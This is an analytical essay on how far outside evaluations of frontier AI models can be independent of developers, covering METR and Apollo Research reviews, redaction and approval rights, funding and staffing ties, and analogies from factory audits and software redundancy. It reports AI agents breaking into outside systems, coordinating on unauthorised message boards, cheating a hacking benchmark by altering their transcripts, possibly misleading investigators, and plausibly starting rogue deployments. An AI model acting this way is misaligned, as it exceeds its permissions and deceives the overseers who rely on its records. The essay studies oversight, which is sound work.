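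Such a follow-up can move the result in only one direction, because nobody asked the employees who had answered "unlikely" to reconsider. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It considered the follow-up a minor issue and worried more about how coarse the answers were and whether employees could judge the model's effect on their work. In METR's earlier randomised trials of AI and programmers' productivity, people had judged such effects poorly.

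Anthropic had tried to show that the model couldn't completely automate AI research. METR also objected that research could become much faster, and much more dangerous, even if people still chose its overall direction. It wanted evidence for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, since the report used AI research as an early warning for all of them. A reviewer can raise objections like these without running the model, because they would apply even if every number in the report were correct.

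The review also exposed an omission in Anthropic's report, which said that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and removed the objection from an updated version of its review.

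METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field of research. METR's agreement therefore provides some confirmation of Anthropic's claim, but only because of this outside evidence. The review of the report mainly showed that Anthropic's own evidence was weaker than the company thought.

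In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work or that of its users. It used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations, as well as documents from Anthropic. It found several of the report's supporting claims weak, and gave some weight to the fact that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

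Later reviews show how the information a reviewer receives affects what it can conclude. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. In the spring, METR had mostly been able to say only that the evidence was too weak. With more data, it could give its own answer to a question on which Anthropic had taken a position. METR was also going beyond a review by carrying out its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

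The review of the August report's section on misalignment was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

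A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can still reach a less favourable view than the developer. But the reviewers were reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities, and the tests of those abilities could be wrong. In the same report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Reviewing how the company reasoned from its test results can't show whether the models held back during the tests.

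### Records that are missing or false

METR's review of the employee survey depended on Anthropic's account of the answers. METR saw the questions but saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. If a summary had left out an employee's doubts, METR would have had no way to know. The missing answer became known because Anthropic disclosed it.

A developer can also leave out evidence that it doesn't know it has. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts.

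Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR had reviewed Anthropic's arguments about that model in March and April, so it could not have considered the incident in either review. We can't tell whether the incident would have changed METR's conclusions, but a model breaking into real systems was clearly relevant to a report on sabotage.

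The way the incident surfaced is a reason to ask for raw records. If METR had requested only a written account of the three known incidents, Anthropic's staff would have had less reason to look for other transcripts. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. The wider search gave much better coverage than before, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and the reviewing model may share some of their blind spots.

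The January incident also shows a limit of evidence from real use. METR had taken some reassurance from the lack of reported problems after the release of Opus 4.6. The lack of reports is informative only if someone would probably notice and report a problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to find this one in its own records.

Records can also be false, even when the developer shares them in good faith. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had used to cooperate, and about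 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents had been trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be exploited in the intended way. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers, so they looked for ways to alter their transcripts. Some learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. The investigators found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

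These alterations were small, but the 7% figure includes only those the investigators detected. A reviewer who received only a summary of the transcripts would have relied on any false entries without knowing it. The investigators could find some of them because they had the transcripts. But some of the agents' communications were missing from the data, and OpenAI had set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If OpenAI didn't know about the boards at that time, it couldn't have included them among the incidents it reported to METR.

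The investigators also had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the misconduct, and said they couldn't rule out that it had lied or misled them. Repeating the analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let the investigators share its confidential transcripts with that model.

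## Staff backgrounds, funding and working relationships

An evaluator with its own tasks, good access and complete records can still depend on a developer through its staff and funding. These ties can distort an evaluation in two ways, which need different remedies.

An evaluator has an interest if it would gain from a particular finding. For example, a tester who owns shares in a developer may be too ready to accept an innocent explanation for a suspicious transcript. An evaluator shares a developer's outlook if both have staff who learned the work in the same places and overlook the same things. Two people who learned elicitation at the same company may try the same prompts and give up at the same point, even if neither would gain from a favorable result.

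If a staff member has a financial interest in a developer, such as shares, the evaluator can disclose it so that readers can discount the result, or take that person off the evaluation. Neither step addresses an outlook that evaluators share with the developer. A replacement who trained at that company may miss the same things its staff miss. If the evaluator discloses someone's former job, readers learn that a shared blind spot is possible, but not what it is.

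### Where evaluators' staff come from

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a researcher at OpenAI, one of the companies METR evaluates. She left in 2022 to start METR, which had 35 staff by August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Business Insider article. One founder's career is weak evidence about how a whole organisation tests models. METR names 25 technical staff on its website but doesn't list their earlier employers, so readers can't tell from the page how many came from developers.

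People also move between outside evaluators. Ryan Greenblatt represented Redwood Research in the summer investigation of OpenAI's agents, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. Such moves matter to a reader comparing two outside evaluations, because the same person's habits may have shaped both.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, as regulators sometimes join firms they used to oversee. An assessor who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Recusal rules can't easily deal with this, because hoping for a job, unlike owning shares, leaves no record.

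Koivula and Tlaie also point out that people who leave a developer often can't sell their shares in it for some time. A former employee who joins an evaluator may therefore have a financial interest in the developer until they sell, as well as a shared outlook from their training there that lasts after the sale.

An evaluator and a developer can come to share an outlook without exchanging staff. METR developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of ability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. According to its *Careers* page, METR has also contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1.

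When METR assesses a company whose policy it has influenced, both start from similar ideas about which abilities are dangerous and what evidence would reveal them. If those ideas leave out a route to serious harm, both may fail to look for it. METR's influence has probably improved developers' policies, but it also makes agreement between METR and a developer weaker evidence that they are asking the right questions.

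### How METR and Apollo Research are funded

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Most of its funding comes from donations by individuals, foundations and pooled funds. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. Its short public statement of the donation rule doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares in a developer.

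Developers give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for testing the donors' models, so they support its general work. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for the same computing from donations or do less. METR doesn't say how much the tokens are worth, so it is hard to judge how much pressure a threat to withdraw them would create.

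METR also receives money from governments. The AI Security Institute both funds METR and partners with it, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR is therefore not fully separate from the government bodies whose findings might confirm its own.

The financial interest is probably slight, since neither government body obviously gains when METR reports that a company's model is safe. Shared methods are a bigger concern. METR advises the European office on technical methods, and both METR and the British institute use Inspect, so they may make some of the same errors.

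METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it hasn't been able to mitigate, but readers can't fully check this. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR, and applies them to information about METR's funding and its relationships with developers.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should develop into an established industry with properly paid evaluators. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, recuses staff who have a financial interest in those organisations, and refuses work that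 would misrepresent its research.

These rules prevent a developer from paying more for a clean result, but Apollo could still want the developer's next contract. Koivula and Tlaie warn that an assessor may come to rely on regular work from one company. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The danger is greatest when one client provides much of an evaluator's income. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund that chooses the assessors.

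Donations can also give an evaluator an interest in the result. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more use of evaluations. To a critic, those groups seem to be lobbying for the evaluators' income. Leicht also thinks that evaluators get more attention for frightening results than for reassuring ones. An evaluator that depends on donations might therefore gain from finding a danger, whereas a developer's payments might create the opposite incentive.

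How much a result should persuade a reader depends partly on which result would have benefited the evaluator. A reassuring finding is more credible from an evaluator that would have gained from an alarming one, though the evaluator could still have missed a danger because it shares the developer's outlook.

Developers may also welcome some alarming results, because results showing that a model is dangerous often show that it is capable. Leicht thinks developers have used such findings to promote their models. When a developer and an evaluator both report that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, both may benefit from the attention, so outsiders have another reason to check the logs.

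### Pay, training and familiarity in factory audits

Factory audits provide evidence of how such ties affect what auditors report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that buy from the factories. Its auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages and locked emergency exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

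The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain their results. They also accounted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
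| The team's most-trained member had taken one more auditing course | 2% more |
| The team had men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |

The difference associated with payment is about 0.6 violations per audit. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they didn't base the decision on a factory's record, so it is less likely that factories paid for audits when they expected to do well. The result fits the idea that auditors are more lenient with whoever pays them, but the data include only the violations that auditors reported, so we can't tell how many they missed.

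Familiarity could affect auditors' interests or their outlook. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers, or may recheck what they checked last time and miss new problems, but they can't tell which explanation is right. An embedded evaluator will become much more familiar with a company than an auditor who visits occasionally, but will also see far more. Even if familiarity had a similar effect at an AI company, the benefit of that access could outweigh a 4% loss.

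Short and colleagues found that a team whose most-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than a team whose most-trained member had taken two, a larger difference than the 0.6 violations associated with who paid. Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. An inexperienced team with no financial tie to a factory could therefore miss more violations than a skilled team paid by the factory.

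### Separately written programs that failed together

The factory audits can't isolate the effect of a shared outlook. A software experiment comes closer, because its participants worked separately and had nothing to gain from making the same mistakes.

The experiment tested N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Engineers proposed the method in 1978, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in it now that language models can write programs cheaply. Predictions of very high reliability depend on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

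In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

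Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each one, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Based on the paper's statistics, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

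Separating the programmers by university did not stop them from making the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every fault shared between programs appeared at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought the specification was clear.

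Another possible cause of the shared errors is that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. If difficulty causes shared errors, recruiting people from different places will remove only some of them. Evaluators who have never worked for an AI developer may still miss the same hidden ability in a model that the developer's staff miss, because it is hard for anyone to elicit.

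The experiment led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs in six programming languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

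In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, from around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the rival study had checked whether failures were independent. They also objected that the study's 64-page specification told programmers which algorithms to use, which left them little room to write different programs.

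The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The NASA group used a development method close to the critics' own, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. After running the programs on about 921,000 inputs, the group also rejected the assumption that they fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the group's paper, explains that backups work well in hardware because physical parts wear out independently, whereas design faults in software need not cause independent failures.

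Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for the problem they had studied. Their data also show that separate programs were very useful. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a typical single program. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million.

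A second AI evaluation could similarly be well worth having yet provide much less evidence than an independent one. The size of the effect won't carry over, because the students all worked from one specification, while evaluators can choose different questions and methods. Measuring the effect directly may also be impractical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

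### Whether to exclude former developer staff

If people with the same training make the same errors, an evaluator could refuse to hire anyone who has worked for a developer. The main objection is that few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at the companies that build those models. Without them, evaluators could miss many more problems.

There is good evidence that qualified staff are scarce. Barnes said that METR could raise the money to grow but could not find enough people, even though it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR also promises base pay competitive with top AI companies, which suggests that it is trying to hire the same people. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills needed for the strong system of independent auditors proposed in Massachusetts, and that training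 more may take longer than many realise.

Whether exclusion would be worth the loss of skill depends on how many errors come from shared training. In the earlier example, the developer and the outside evaluator each missed 240 of 800 capable models, 160 of them because of a shared fault. Suppose that fault is a blind spot the evaluator's staff acquired while working for the developer. Both tests miss the same 170 capable models, so the evaluator misses 71% of the 240 that the developer missed. A team with no such background and fully independent errors could miss up to 71% of all capable models before its clean result became weaker evidence than the evaluator's.

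The answer changes if the blind spot hides the ability in only 40 models, or 5%, while each test still misses 240 in total. The two tests then have about 93 misses in common. The team without a developer background provides weaker evidence if it misses more than 39% of capable models. The experienced team misses 30%, so a fairly modest loss of skill would outweigh the gain in independence.

This calculation assumes the best case for excluding former employees, in which the new team's errors would be completely unrelated to the developer's. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes, even though they were split between two universities and most had little professional experience. Former employees may also know which of a developer's tests are weak and which records to request, so they could be especially good at finding what the developer missed.

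Evaluators can avoid some of this trade-off by hiring both kinds of people and having them test separately before they compare results. A former developer employee might know the best way to run the model, while a security researcher from another field might try an attack that nobody at the company had considered.

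## Developer control over what is published

Even when outside evaluators work independently of a developer and of one another, the public may see only the results the developer was willing to release. If five evaluators test a model and the only published report describes no problems, readers need to know what happened to the other four evaluations.

A developer can control publication in several ways. A right of approval lets it block a report or require changes to the wording. A right of redaction lets it remove information before the report is published. It may be entitled to delay publication, possibly until after people needed the findings. It may be free to withdraw from an evaluation before publication, so outsiders never learn it took place. A developer also writes its own system cards and chooses which outside results to quote in them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025)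 that it includes outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

### When only clean results appear

Suppose, as before, that a test misses a dangerous ability in 30% of the models that have it and never gives a false positive. Five outside evaluators, whose errors are independent, test the same model. The developer quotes a clean result in its system card if it has one, and doesn't publish any results that show the ability.

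If the model lacks the ability, all five results are clean, so the developer always has one to quote. If the model has the ability, each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding it, and the chance that all five do is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The developer therefore has at least one clean result to quote with probability 0.832.

The quoted result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.832, or about 1.2. It raises an undecided reader's probability that the model lacks the ability only from 0.5 to 0.546. If a single evaluator would also have published an alarming result, a clean result from that evaluator has a ratio of 3.33 and raises the probability to 0.769.

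A reader who checked the methods of the evaluator quoted in the card would find no fault in them. But one developer decided what to do with the results of all five tests, so the public evidence is not independent even though the tests are. The problem gets worse as more evaluators take part.

| Outside tests begun | Chance that a dangerous model gets at least one clean result | Likelihood ratio of the quoted clean result | Probability that the model lacks the ability |
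|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 3.33 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 1.96 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 1.20 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 1.03 | 0.507 |

Readers can recover the lost evidence if they know how many tests began and can count the reports. Suppose the developer now allows every clean report to be published and blocks every alarming one. If readers know of five tests and see five clean reports, the likelihood ratio is 3.33 to the fifth power, or about 412, and the probability that the model lacks the ability is 0.998. If they see only one, the other four evaluators must have found the ability, so readers know that the model is dangerous even though they have seen no alarming report.

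Real evaluators also abandon work for innocent reasons. Suppose 20% of clean reports never appear because the evaluator ran out of time, and the developer still blocks every alarming one. Each clean report that appears still favours the model lacking the ability by 3.33 to 1. A report goes missing 76% of the time if the model has the ability and 20% of the time if it lacks it, so each missing report favours the model having the ability by 3.8 to 1. The reader's probability that the model lacks the ability is 0.970 after four clean reports and one missing, but 0.016 after one clean report and four missing.

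The public rarely knows how many evaluations were done in total, published or not. METR lists its published evaluations, starting with one of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, but that list can't show whether other evaluations went unpublished.

Counting tests also doesn't protect readers against changes to the wording. Suppose readers know that a single evaluator tested the model, and the developer can get a quarter of alarming reports rewritten to read as clean. A dangerous model then receives a clean-looking report with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3.33 to 2.1. Readers have no reason to suspect anything because the expected report has appeared, so in that respect the power to edit conclusions is more harmful than the power to block them.

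### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. The model cheated too often for a reliable measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation.

According to a footnote by METR, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve conclusions about safety. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone, or lead to any other changes that it considered problematic. It could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust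 formal oversight".

The published text contains much that a company might have preferred to leave out, including the model's unusually high rate of cheating. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the informal understanding. But the overall conclusion, that the model did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement, was convenient for the company, so this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have kept to the understanding if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

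METR was comfortable with the arrangement as an experiment. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and it wanted to try out evaluation methods without the friction of formal oversight. That is a reasonable way to develop methods, but it does not settle how much the public should rely on the results in the meantime.

### The report on four companies

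METR had already published on better terms a month earlier. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that to change substantially within months.

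METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

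Any of the companies could also leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have read METR's private report about it and then dropped out. Four companies stayed to the end, but under these terms readers would not have heard about any others that left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

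METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and it wrote that this had affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It had offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It had also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

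Dropping a claim that is both shaky and irrelevant is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons between companies is a greater loss to readers. If one of the four companies monitored its agents much less carefully than the others, readers may be unable to tell which one, so the report is weak evidence for or against what any single company says about itself. It is better evidence about the industry as a whole. For that purpose, letting companies withdraw without disclosure is the bigger weakness, because a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

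### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

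The central estimate in Anthropic's published sentence was accurate, but the sentence could still have reassured readers too much. METR could point this out only because it had seen the private version and was free to discuss the difference.

METR published its own assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

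The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmark results. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. It estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. Other reasonable choices in the analysis, such as assuming a different distribution of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

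METR also drew on evidence other than benchmarks. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

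This assessment falls between a review of Anthropic's work and a re-measurement, because METR did its own analysis and interviews but used Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. If Anthropic had scored its newest models too generously, METR's estimate would also be too high.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic had asked METR to hide. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be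 ideal".

### The request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. He asked for the complete assessment, or an explanation of each redaction, by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, told Byrne in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not address them individually. She accepted that they made it hard for others to verify METR's work, called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing, and said the company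 broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for the full text in confidence by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that it did not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee that would keep them confidential. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

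Anthropic's worry about rivals is partly about safety. Its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against that. Byrne's offer of confidentiality addresses much of this concern, since the committee does not build AI models. The material could still leak, but Anthropic had already accepted some of that risk by showing it to METR.

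If the committee obtains the full text, it will be able to check whether METR's evidence supports its conclusions. It could not tell from the text alone whether Anthropic's underlying data were correct. Anthropic's agreement with METR does not show this either, because both relied on much of the same data.

### Publication terms for embedded evaluators

In October, Anthropic announced broadly similar terms for METR's embedded team, with a redaction right but no veto. According to EconoTimes, the redaction right covers certain sensitive findings, which sounds narrower than Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR began that assessment two months before the announcement, so the terms may differ.

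OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research limits redaction more explicitly. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages models to work against their developers and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. According to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

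The rule against removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. If Apollo found that a monitor missed a certain kind of deception, the details would be embarrassing and confidential, and OpenAI could truthfully cite confidentiality as its reason for removing them. OpenAI has included a procedure for resolving disputes, which may matter most in cases like this.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. Without such proof, it would need OpenAI's formal attestation.

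The rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's mistake as fact. It also gives OpenAI control over the statements Apollo can't check, which may include the most important warnings. But if OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they would not under the silent exit in METR's earlier project.

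| Evaluation | Developer's power over conclusions | Developer's power over evidence | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | No approval right, but any company could leave silently | Each company could redact or anonymise its non-public information | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text | That OpenAI had this power, and that METR's conclusions did not change |
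| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | No veto | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information and may decline to attest to employees' statements | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

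OpenAI's terms also allow for delay. According to Constantin, the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The company's November protocols provide for a disclosure period before publication. Security researchers have long given software companies time to repair a flaw before describing it in public. Delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a way around a model's safeguards, but the case for it is weaker when the finding is about how capable a model is, since there may be nothing to repair.

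A delay can also benefit a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's November assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to hold the assessment back, but a company with the right to delay publication by a month could have kept such a report from investors until after the sale.

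### What readers can infer from a redacted report

There are good reasons to allow some redaction. Attackers can learn how to defeat a safeguard from a report that explains how an evaluator did it. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of trade secrets. A developer that couldn't protect its secrets would probably show evaluators less.

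A well-informed evaluator whose evidence is unpublished can be more useful than one who publishes everything but saw little. In the earlier example, the poorly equipped outsider missed 60% of capable models and the embedded evaluator missed 10%. If secrecy left so many mistakes uncorrected that the embedded evaluator's miss rate tripled to 30%, its clean report, taken alone, would still have a likelihood ratio of 3.33, compared with 1.67 for the outsider's published one.

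How much a redaction hinders readers depends on what it removes. Readers can usually judge how serious a security flaw is without the instructions for exploiting it. At Anthropic, however, the redactions removed much of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

An evaluator can partly make up for redactions by judging them on the public's behalf. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and discussed the redactions in its review. This works only for material that the developer put into a draft and then removed. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report, but that report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers had not considered whether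 leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

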